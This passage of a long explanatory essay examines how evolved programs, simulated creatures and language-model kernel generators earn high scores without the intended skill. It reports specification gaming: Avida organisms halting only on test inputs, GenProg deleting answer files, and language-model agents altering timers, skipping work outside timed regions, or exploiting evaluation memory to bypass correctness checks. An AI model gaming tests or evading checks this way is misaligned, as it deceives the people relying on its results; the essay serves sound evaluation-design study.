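This comparison puts organisms that cannot learn at a disadvantage. Undecided alleles are useless to them, so three-quarters of their starting alleles are effectively wrong. A fairer comparison would start them with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. The curve that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results without learning implies a success rate of about 14 percent from that start, close to the 16.7 percent with learning. The choice of starting alleles also helps to explain why the 2015 paper they co-wrote called the benefit of learning an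 illusion. Whether learning guides evolution in this model therefore depends heavily on which population is used for comparison.

The criticism does not affect the point about completion time, because selection can remove most of the need to learn without making the answer fully inborn. An organism with two undecided genes left needs only four trials on average.

Fontanari and Santos also found that the fully inborn answer most often replaced learning completely when the trial limit was about 2^(0.4N), where N is the number of genes. For 20 genes, that is 256 trials. Because the score depends on the fraction of the limit that remains, each trial then lowers fitness about four times as much as with a limit of 1,000. An organism with three undecided switches loses about 3 percent of its fitness instead of 0.8 percent. With a much lower limit, learners rarely succeed, so they cannot lead the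 population to the answer.

Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in networks evolved to recognise patterns. The inherited part of the networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or a great deal. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, at least, very easy learning slows evolution because organisms with good genes finish at almost the same time as those with mediocre ones.

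### When the clock includes the learning

Selection replaces learning only if learning costs something. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, lists three costs. Learning uses energy, it takes time during which the individual performs poorly, and mistakes made along the way can do harm. If an individual learns a behaviour that another has from birth, then

fitness of the learner = fitness of the behaviour if inborn − cost of learning

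Once everyone can learn the behaviour, individuals differ mainly in the cost, and selection favours those that have less to learn.

Whether the time spent learning counts against an individual depends on when the experimenter measures performance. Mayley distinguishes scoring an individual throughout its life from scoring it only after it has finished learning. Suppose one rat needs ten practice runs to learn a maze that another knows from birth, and both then run it in 20 seconds. Adding up the times of all the runs favours the second rat, while timing only a final run ranks them equally. The second method removes the pressure to replace learning, but it also removes the reward for learning quickly. Tryon's error totals, which covered the learning period, would have favoured any rat born with habits that suited his maze.

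A behaviour may stay learned even when having to learn it is a disadvantage. Mayley points out that a population can move from a learned behaviour to an inborn one only if small genetic changes reduce the amount of learning step by step. Hinton and Nowlan guaranteed this by giving each connection its own gene, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. The relation between genes and behaviour is much less direct in animals. Mayley gives the example of English, which would be very hard to specify genetically even if it never changed, while an inherited tendency to learn languages is enough for people to acquire it.

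Evolution can also make learning faster. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), neural networks evolved over generations without inheriting their parents' learned connection strengths, and later generations learned significantly faster. The paper interprets this as evidence that evolution favours acquiring new knowledge quickly. However, faster learning alone does not establish this, because a network may also learn faster if it starts closer to the answer.

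### When learning survives

A fixed answer works only as long as the problem stays the same. The biologist John Maynard Smith, quoted by Santos and colleagues, described the Baldwin effect as one in which a learned trait can become inborn in a fixed environment, where the best thing to learn stays constant. Hinton and Nowlan accept that unpredictable surroundings are a good reason to leave some decisions to learning, but they treat this as a separate matter because their model has a fixed target. Mayley adds that learning lets individuals respond to changes too fast for evolution to follow, a point he takes from earlier work by Ackley and Littman.

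Harvey's fitness figures make it possible to estimate how often the right settings must change for learning to remain an advantage. Suppose the right setting for one connection sometimes reverses between generations while the other 19 stay the same. An organism with only that connection undecided has an expected fitness of 19.962. With a fixed gene instead, it would score 20 when the gene was right but only 1 after a reversal. The fixed gene therefore gains 0.038 in most generations and loses almost 19 in the others. Leaving the connection undecided gives higher average fitness if reversals occur more often than about once in 500 generations.

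When learning is slow, the problem has to change much more often for selection to preserve learning. With ten undecided switches, fixing one to the current right setting raises expected fitness from 7.868 to 11.649. Leaving that switch undecided is better only if the right setting reverses in more than about 35 percent of generations. This comparison uses average fitness in a single generation and leaves out how the population recovers after a reversal, but it shows that occasional changes can be enough to preserve fast learning and still too rare to preserve slow learning.

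Learning also helps only if what an agent discovers early in life stays true long enough to be useful later, even though its offspring will have to discover something different. If the exit of a maze moves at random before every run, remembering where it was last time is useless.

### Food and poison

An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune met both conditions but at first failed to produce learning. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers evolved neural networks to study catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys what a network learned before. The networks repeatedly encountered several objects and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. Their connections could change in response. To prevent evolution from building in the answers, the researchers randomly reassigned which objects were edible in each generation.

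High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including the input needed to tell objects apart. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating after poison and abstaining after food, without learning anything about the objects. Because the alternation stayed the same while the edible objects changed every generation, evolution built the alternation into the networks.

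This shortcut can score better than real learning. Suppose a network meets four foods and four poisons, five times each. A good learner must guess the first time it meets each object, so it makes about four mistakes in 40 choices. A network that follows the alternation guesses only once. If the order is random, the learner still makes about four mistakes, but the alternating network makes about 20.

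Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune randomised the order in which choices were presented so that agents could not inherit a fixed sequence of answers. They scored agents on correct choices, but the same problem could arise when agents are scored on completion time. If a maze's exit moves every generation but always lies beyond the third opening, agents can inherit a habit of counting openings instead of learning where the exit is.

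Changing the problem keeps learning necessary only if the changes leave no pattern that a fixed rule can exploit. Two mazes used in turn may not be enough, because agents could inherit both routes and recognise each maze by its first junction. Even a new maze for every agent may not be enough. In any maze whose walls are all connected, keeping one hand on the wall eventually leads from the entrance to the exit, so an agent born with that rule can solve many unfamiliar mazes without remembering any turns. That is sufficient if the intended skill is finding a way out. To select for learning a route instead, the experimenter could let each agent run its new maze several times and score how much its time improves between the first run and the last. But an agent can also improve that score by being slow on the first run.

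## Digital organisms that raised the score without the skill

In Avida, a platform where self-copying programs compete for processor time, organisms once evolved to stop copying themselves whenever a test was timing them. This resembles an agent that gains by being slow on its first run. Lehman and colleagues include the case in their collection, along with others in which creatures scored for walking fell over instead and a program passed a sorting test by returning nothing. The researchers closed most of the loopholes soon after finding them, but the cases are still worth studying because the accounts usually include what the experimenter measured, what evolved instead and which change fixed the problem.

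### How Avida rewards problem-solving

Avida feeds numbers to each organism. If the organism outputs the correct result of a rewarded task, Avida raises its merit, which speeds up its processor. Many of the tasks are logic operations on binary numbers. One of the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), compares two 32-digit numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match. For example, comparing 1100 and 1010 gives 1001.

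A faster processor means faster replication, so a short time to replicate is a sign of problem-solving. But an organism can also replicate faster by copying itself more efficiently, as in this invented example:

| Organism | Merit | Gestation time | Merit ÷ gestation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Solves a task | 2 | 250 | 0.008 |
| Copies itself more efficiently | 1 | 125 | 0.008 |

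The last two organisms replicate equally fast, and an experimenter who saw only their rates could not tell which one solves the task.

The rewards can produce the skill. Richard Lenski, Ofria and others let 50 populations evolve for 16,000 generations, with small rewards for simple operations and larger ones for complex operations. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in Discover (2005) that EQU evolved in 23 of the populations, but never when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler operations. Ofria later limited the supply of numbers, so that the reward for a task fell when organisms used up its numbers quickly. Every population then evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. He suspects this happened because several kinds of organism evolved side by side, giving more opportunities for success.

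Even in these experiments, replication rate was a poor guide to the value of some mutations. Lehman and colleagues report that several mutations in the lineage leading to EQU lowered fitness, in two cases by half, but prepared the genome for a later mutation that completed the function. An experimenter who deleted every organism less fit than its parent would have deleted ancestors of the organisms that performed EQU.

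Whether a high score reflects the intended skill can also depend on how broadly the experimenter defines it. In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense which way to turn but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take a step too many. One organism scored perfectly by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it is one if the task is to follow that trail. On a longer trail, the same count would stop the organism too early. If the intended skill is following unfamiliar trails, the step counter is a shortcut, much like an inborn route through a maze.

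### Ofria's test for faster mutants

Ofria's experiment grew out of research on evolution at high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) used digital organisms to confirm a prediction that selection at such rates favours the cluster of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. An organism whose mutant offspring still copy themselves well can therefore beat a faster one whose mutant offspring mostly fail.

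Ofria wanted to study this robustness to mutation separately from the benefit of solving tasks. He set Avida to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the new mutant copied itself in isolation from the population. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest, so replication rates should not have been able to rise.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, but then began to climb. Ofria eventually realised that his test gave the organisms the same input numbers every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They seemed unable to copy themselves in the test, so the system let them stay. Back in the population, they received other numbers, performed the rewarded tasks and replicated quickly.

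The organisms did not have to know that there was a test. Suppose a thousand mutants acquire a rewarded task, and one of them also has a fault that makes it halt on a particular number. If the test happens to use that number, the system deletes the other 999 and keeps the faulty one, which then replicates faster than everything around it. The test results also contained a clue. Organisms that could not replicate would have left no descendants, so a thriving population whose members all failed to replicate in the test must have been behaving differently outside it.

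Ofria then drew the test's inputs at random from the same distribution as in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of not performing it during the test and therefore surviving.

The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a survivor did not have to pass again. If the surviving strain gained 10 percent on its competitors each generation, it would make up for the halving of its expected numbers within eight generations, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.1.

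Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He was now judging organisms by their replication in the population, so behaving differently in a test no longer helped them.

In this case the organisms had the skill, and their poor test results were misleading. Ofria used the test to screen out mutants that were faster than their parents, but organisms evolved that were faster and still passed. This is the reverse of a fast score without the skill, but it arose in the same way, because selection acted on behaviour in the test while the experimenter cared about behaviour elsewhere.

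Lehman and colleagues cite the research on mutation rates as background to the experiment, but they cite no paper on the experiment itself and do not say how many times Ofria ran it or how far the rates rose. But the article in Discover, published 13 years before their collection, described how Ofria tested each mutant and killed the ones with beneficial mutations.

### GenProg and its tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. The intended skill is doing the program's job correctly, and the measure is the number of tests a candidate passes. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, describes negative tests, which trigger the bug, and positive tests, which represent what the program must still be able to do.

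Westley Weimer, who helped develop GenProg, listed many of its odder repairs in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). His first example is a small web server. A bug in how it received data from users left it open to outside attack. The researchers supplied five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching the home page, and one that exposed the bug. GenProg removed the server's ability to receive such data, which fixed the bug and passed all the tests. After the researchers added one more test of ordinary behaviour, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

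MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was sorted. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. To rule this out, a test must also check that the output contains the same items as the input. Weimer reports that more tests again led to a better repair.

Other experiments scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the comparison then gave it and all its peers perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues trace this case to a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer on evolving assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out.

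Deleting the files gave the program little advantage over the other candidates. Once every candidate has a perfect score, selection cannot favour any of them, and the covariance between any trait and fitness in Robertson's identity falls to zero. Only candidates scored before the files disappeared would be at a disadvantage. The deletion ruined the experiment by ending selection, and it could do so without spreading through the population.

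GenProg also produced the programs that escaped a limit on processor time by sleeping forever. The researchers had set the limit to catch endless loops, and a limit on wall-clock time would have caught the sleeping programs too. But sleeping does not by itself produce correct output, and neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report that these programs passed the other tests.

In another case, the scoring software was faulty. When a program ends, the operating system returns a number that shows how it ended. The tests for the programming language PHP and the software that connected them to GenProg used different conventions for this number, so a crash could count as a pass, and GenProg evolved programs that always crashed.

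Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. One of his examples is a test that passes any program finishing within ten seconds. An empty program would pass because it finishes almost immediately, so a short completion time is meaningful only if the test also checks that the program did the work.

### Simulated bodies

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. For movement on land, he measured each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would push themselves along with limbs or bend like snakes. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

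Falling scored especially well because the test was short. A rigid pole that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by half its length, so a 20-metre pole would average 1 metre per second over ten seconds, and a taller pole would average more. Either pole would beat a creature that walked steadily at 0.3 metres per second. Over 100 seconds, the walker would beat the 20-metre pole, whose average would drop to 0.1 metres per second because it can fall only once.

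Sims kept the ten-second test but removed the energy stored in an upright body. Before measuring speed, he simulated each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking. For swimming, where one strong push could produce a high average speed, he gave more weight to speed in the last part of the test.

Some of Sims's creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics. An early version calculated motion well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when parts moved very fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, gaining enough energy from these errors to move at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The video on his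 web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes of the unexpected methods. Researchers who later rebuilt his system with off-the-shelf physics software also warned of the software's deficiencies in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*.

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presents another method for evolving bodies and controllers together. Lehman and colleagues, who cite that paper, report that Krčah bred creatures to jump and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures that evolved were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving.

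To prevent this, Krčah changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times higher. He watched them and found that they had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, each creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

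The second measure failed because it followed one particular block. A better measure would use the height of the lowest part at each moment. When the foot of a toppling pole is in the air, its head is near the ground, so the pole would score close to zero. Sims used a measure of this kind for his own jumpers. The account does not include Krčah's eventual solution.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from many small cells, to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these robots were more stable. Robots with only a few cells evolved. During each long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them back out. The pushes gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated as they drifted quickly across the ground.

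A longer time step lets a cell sink deeper before the simulator checks it. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre in a thousandth of a second and 1 centimetre in a hundredth. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, as in a spring, the longer step makes the push ten times stronger. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed how the simulator calculated its steps. Their system also produced robots that crawled like inchworms and others that galloped somewhat like horses.

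### Two routes to a high score

These populations reached their scores in two main ways. Either a trait other than the intended skill earned the score while the measurement worked as the experimenter had set it up, or the candidate changed the measurement. The two are easy to tell apart by imagining the same candidate scored again with a measuring apparatus it cannot affect, because the score would hold up only in the first case.

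| Case | What earned the score | Effect of protecting the apparatus |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's towers | Falling over | Score stays high |
| Krčah's poles | Turning upside down | Score stays high |
| GenProg's sorting program | Returning an empty list | Score stays high |
| GenProg's sleeping programs | Doing no computation | Still within the limit |
| Ofria's organisms | Halting on the test's inputs | Still pass the test |
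| GenProg's deleted files | Removing the correct answers | Score collapses |
| Cheney's robots | A small body that lengthened the time step | Score collapses |

Ofria's organisms belong to the first route because they did not change his test. They actually stopped replicating in it, so the measurement was accurate for those conditions.

The two problems need different fixes. When a candidate scores well through another trait, the experimenter has to change what the fitness function counts, for example by requiring a sorted list to contain the original items. When a candidate changes the measurement, a better definition of the skill does not help. The experimenter has to protect the measurement instead, for example by putting the answer files where candidates cannot delete them or by simulating every body with the same time step. Both problems have appeared again in programs that language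 models evolve for speed.

A trait that changes the measurement spreads through a population only if it helps the individual that has it more than it helps the others. Cheney's robots met this condition because each small body lengthened the time step only in its own trial, and offspring inherited the small body. The program that deleted the answer files gained no such advantage, because its peers benefited just as much.

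Exploiting a bug without altering anything falls between the two routes. Sims's twitching swimmers and the crashing PHP programs took the first route by exploiting existing faults in the apparatus, but the remedy was to repair it.

None of these cases requires intent. GenProg's random edits also produced programs that killed the process that had started them, used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself, and sent developers so much e-mail that Amazon suspected the researchers of spamming. As far as Weimer reports, this behaviour earned no points. It appeared because random changes to programs can do almost anything, and a program that deletes the answers can arise the same way.

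### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for stories, and received 90 submissions. The revised version of their collection presents 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" selection. The collection shows that such outcomes occur in many kinds of system and to experienced researchers, but not how often. People sent in stories because something surprising had happened, so even the full set of 90 leaves out the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. The 50 populations in the EQU experiment are more informative about frequency, because the researchers counted the failures as well as the successes.

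In their collection, Lehman and colleagues write that the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They also conclude that surprises in general are common. The first claim may well be true, but it rests on the judgement of people in the field. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, and note that it would depend on self-reports, as the anecdotes do.

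Many of the people who tell the stories also did the experiments. They know details that nobody else could supply, but they were sometimes recalling events from twenty years earlier, and stories tend to become neater with retelling. Older records, such as Sims's film and Weimer's talk, are therefore valuable. Krčah's tenfold improvement has less support, because the collection gives neither the number of runs nor the scores.

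The problem could also look rarer than it is because striking cases are more likely to be reported. A creature that somersaults instead of jumping is easy to notice and fun to describe, but researchers may never suspect a population that has only stopped hesitating at junctions. Researchers also tend to publish only the final, successful version of an experiment. Lehman and colleagues say this hides earlier failures from readers, who may then expect a published method to work at the first attempt.

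An implausibly good result can be legitimate. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals. The system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested a solution on every possible case, and it was correct each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. The researchers could test every case because a multiplexer has a limited number of possible inputs, unlike most mazes or sorting programs.

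Researchers later checked 55 defects that GenProg had reportedly repaired. For 37 of them, none of the reported patches gave correct outputs even for the inputs in the tests. Errors in the software that validated the patches had caused it to accept them. The researchers then built a system that could only remove functions from a program, and it did as well as GenProg.

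## Evolving programs for running time

An engineer who evolves a program to run faster wants the speed itself, so running time is a much better measure here than it was for rats or digital organisms. Even so, people usually assume from a low time that the program still gives the right answers, uses a better method, and will also be fast on other inputs and other computers, none of which can be confirmed by timing it.

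### Genetic improvement and substitutes for clock time

Genetic improvement applies mutation and selection to existing software, for example to repair bugs, as GenProg does, or to make programs faster. In work published in 2015, William Langdon and Mark Harman evolved a faster version of Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines that finds where short DNA sequences belong in a genome. Their mutations deleted lines, replaced them or copied in others from elsewhere in the program. The evolved version ran about 70 times faster on average than the original, and its matches were slightly better. They had specialised it for one kind of sequence data, so the speedup might not be as large on other data.

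Langdon and Harman counted the lines each candidate executed instead of timing it. Clock time varies from run to run because other programs share the processor and the processor's speed changes. A line count is normally the same every time, so no candidate can be selected because of a lucky measurement. But lines can take very different amounts of time to run. One line may add two numbers while another sorts a million, and if the counter does not include lines executed inside the sorting library, each counts as one. Selection on line counts therefore favors programs that move work into code the counter does not cover.

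Counting processor instructions mostly avoids that problem, since the count can include library code. It still ignores how long the instructions take:

running time = instructions × average cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate

Suppose a program executes 1 billion instructions on a 3 GHz processor at four per cycle, so it finishes in 0.083 seconds. A rival executes only 600 million, but it keeps waiting for data from memory and completes one per cycle, so it needs 0.2 seconds. Selection for low instruction counts would keep the rival, which takes 2.4 times as long. Instruction counts also omit time spent waiting for a disk or a network. Timings are noisy, but averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, while repetition doesn't correct a count's omissions. An experimenter can reduce both problems by using counts to discard clearly wasteful candidates and running times to choose among the rest.

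### Language models as a source of mutations

In most recent work, a language model writes the changes. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The model receives one of the best programs so far, its measurements and a history of earlier attempts, and proposes modified versions. An evaluator scores them, and the best join the set used to produce later versions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, used such a loop to find new algorithms for problems such as matrix multiplication and circle packing. The evaluator can score anything a computer can measure, including speed, in which case programs are selected by their measured running time.

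A model can propose a good idea but fail to turn it into working code, and the idea then gets a bad score. Yan and colleagues therefore train one model to choose what to try and leave the programming to a stronger one. They also note that candidates late in a search are usually small variations on an already strong program, and that the differences between their scores approach the size of the evaluator's noise. The top-scoring program at that stage may only have had the luckiest timing run.

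Always building on the fastest program can also hold a search back. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps every correct program in an archive, so that a controlling model can choose a slower one as the parent. On 75 of 235 problems, the best program had an ancestor that ran at less than 90 percent of the best speed at the time. In one case, a redesign cut the speed from 9.71 times the baseline to 1.52 times, but its descendants reached 27.36 times. The redesign was an initial setback that led to a later gain, like the harmful mutations that led to EQU in Avida.

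Qu and colleagues also compared the controlling model with a conventional rule for choosing parents. Given equal time, the model did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. Each method ran once per problem, and in that experiment the number of measured attempts mattered more than the choice of parent.

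### Kernels, speedups and baselines

Much of this work evolves GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Neural networks run the same few operations an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel saves a lot of computing. Researchers usually report the result as a ratio:

speedup = baseline time ÷ kernel time

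A speedup of 2 means the new kernel takes half as long as the baseline, and a speedup below 1 means the kernel is slower. The baseline is often PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

Suppose a new kernel takes 4 milliseconds and the baseline takes 6, so the speedup is 1.5. If changing one setting cuts the baseline to 3 milliseconds, the same kernel's speedup falls to 0.75. Qu and colleagues report that one set of kernels had an average speedup of 4.47 on an official test site and 11.2 on their own machines. Their local baseline was about 2.11 times slower than the official one, and their processors ran about 1.19 times faster. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2, so none of the difference came from the kernels.

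A large speedup can also mean that the baseline was doing unnecessary work. In a diagonal matrix, every entry off the main diagonal is zero, so multiplying another matrix by it takes one multiplication per entry of the result. The general method takes thousands per entry if the matrix has thousands of rows. The speedup from the shorter method comes from a better algorithm, but its size depends on how wasteful the baseline was.

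Engineers can instead compare a kernel's running time with the minimum the hardware allows. This minimum is the time the processor needs to do the arithmetic or to move the data, whichever is longer. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an NVIDIA H100 processor. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer about 0.03, so a kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has probably not done the work. The check can wrongly flag a kernel that uses a mathematically valid shortcut, such as one for diagonal matrices.

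Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems, found almost no relation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit (a correlation of 0.10). Some kernels ran ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum. The benchmark therefore scores a kernel by

score = (B − L) ÷ ((K − L) + (B − L))

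where K is the kernel's time, B the time of an optimised baseline and L the hardware limit. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 and the baseline 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. This score gives a better idea of how much improvement is still possible, but it too assumes that the kernel did the work the timer was supposed to cover.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

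In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its graphics processors. As Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, language models first translate a PyTorch operation into a correct kernel. The system then prompts several models for new versions, showing them up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and measurements of where the running time goes. It tests and times the new versions, then repeats the process.

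The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University. The median speedup was 1.52 on those 186 tasks and 1.34 on all 250. For a few operations, the reported speedups were 50 or more.

Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company's statement, quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), described evolutionary optimisation with language models as powerful but also able to find ways to trick the software that verifies programs.

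Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a similar fault in kernel testing. If the evaluator looks for a kernel's answer in memory that still holds the correct answer from the reference program, a kernel that computes nothing can pass, and it will be extremely fast. A missing check therefore does more damage in a search for speed than in an ordinary test, because the programs that do the least work gain the most from it, and selection makes them the parents of the next generation. The highest of the original speedups deserved the most suspicion for the same reason, although the diagonal-matrix case shows that a speedup of 50 can be real.

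The same six researchers then proposed a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They write that existing benchmarks have loopholes and test kernels under too few conditions to show whether an improvement generalises.

### What SOL-ExecBench rejected

To build strong baselines for their benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran a group of language-model agents on all 235 problems. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent.

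| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Why the low time was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | The kernel did less exact arithmetic than the task required |
| Altered timing | 134 | The recorded time was not the time taken |
| Work outside the timed region | 100 | The timer missed part of the computation |
| Reused outputs | 67 | The kernel returned an answer it had computed before the timed run |
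| Other | 29 | Rarer forms of hidden or skipped work |

Only altering the timing changes the measurement itself. A kernel that uses lower-precision arithmetic really does run faster, so protecting the timer would not prevent that shortcut.

Lower precision is also the category about which engineers could reasonably disagree. Many neural networks work just as well with rounded numbers, and Lin and colleagues accept some internal rounding if the results stay within tight limits. Whether a kernel that rounds more is a good optimisation or a shortcut depends on how much accuracy its users need, so the benchmark has to specify the required accuracy in advance.

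The 14.5 percent is a share of submissions, not of problems, and includes only submissions that the checks caught. The submissions came from one optimisation system, which made many attempts at each problem, so the figure is not an estimate for language models in general. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers removed problems on which agents could gain speed from an ambiguity in the task description, so the figure might have been higher on a less carefully prepared set.

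### From 1.43 to 0.88

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the speedup on KernelBench would remain with a stronger baseline and more varied tests. Seven language models each wrote five kernels for every problem, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They excluded three problems whose answer was always zero, because a program that only returns zeros solves them correctly.

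Their stronger baseline changes one PyTorch setting to let it multiply matrices in TF32, a slightly less precise format that recent NVIDIA processors have special circuits for. This made PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24 percent of the problems. A kernel that uses these circuits can look impressive against a baseline that does not, even if it only calls the same NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses.

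The original tests drew all inputs from between 0 and 1. The hidden tests repeat them with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. One of the operations, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that simply returned its input, which was correct for every number in the original tests. The kernel had an apparent speedup of 374, but it failed on negative inputs.

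Zhang and colleagues average speedups with a geometric mean, in which a kernel that is twice as fast as PyTorch and one that is half as fast cancel out. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models:

| Problems | Original method | With one correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.90 |
| Short chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (stronger baseline) | 0.85 |
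| All, including whole networks | 1.43 | | 0.88 |

Qu and colleagues cite the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 as the result of a stricter re-evaluation of the best model on KernelBench. Both numbers come from Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with GPT-5.5, so the lower one does not correct a result someone else had published. The stronger baseline alone affected 21.2 percent of problems, the hidden tests alone 11.6 percent, and both 2.4 percent, so the fall does not mainly reflect cheating. On chains of operations, nearly all of the fall came from the stronger baseline.

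The geometric mean also reduces the effect of a single false result. Replacing one speedup of 374 with a speedup of 1 lowers the geometric mean over 100 problems by only about 6 percent. An ordinary average would fall by 3.73, a change that could turn a mediocre result into an excellent one or the reverse.

One objection to the stronger baseline is that it compares kernels that keep full precision with a PyTorch that does not. Zhang and colleagues also tested kernels in BF16, a less precise format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. In that format, GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations, so it could beat a well-configured baseline in some conditions. Each model also had to write its kernels without seeing any test results, so 0.88 is a poor guide to what an evolutionary search could achieve. On the other hand, the baseline ran PyTorch without its compiler,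 which combines operations automatically and would have made the baseline harder to beat on many of the longer problems.

A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory, which the timer doesn't measure. Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch did. Such a kernel might not run at all on a processor with little spare memory.

### Other inputs and machines

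Zhang and colleagues varied the numbers in the hidden tests but kept the input sizes fixed. They consider it normal engineering to write a kernel for one size, and many users run the same sizes repeatedly. Qu and colleagues tested their best kernels on sizes outside the benchmark as well. Early in one search, the fastest kernel had a speedup of 5.73 and passed all the official tests, but rounding errors made it fail on some of the additional sizes. Fixing it reduced the speedup to about 4.2. The search continued from the repaired kernel and eventually reached a speedup of 15.2.

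Speed may not carry over to another processor either. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, point out that even processors of the same generation can differ. NVIDIA's B200, built for data centres, has data-movement circuits that the desktop RTX 5090 lacks, so a kernel that depends on them would need rewriting for the RTX 5090. Selection on one machine favours any program that runs fast there, whether it uses a better general method or exploits that machine's hardware.

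Running time may also leave out the time needed to prepare the program. In one search by Qu and colleagues, the kernel that ran fastest on their machines contained dozens of variants and chose among them when it ran. The official site rejected it three times because it took more than 300 seconds to build. A version with fewer variants passed.

Running time also understates improvements on very short tasks, because starting a kernel takes a few microseconds however good the kernel is. If starting takes 5 microseconds and a better method cuts the computation from 8 microseconds to 4, the total falls from 13 to 9. The measured speedup is only 1.44, although the computation is twice as fast. Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks this short and enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task became more than 500 times longer.

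### Do shortcuts appear when a task is too hard?

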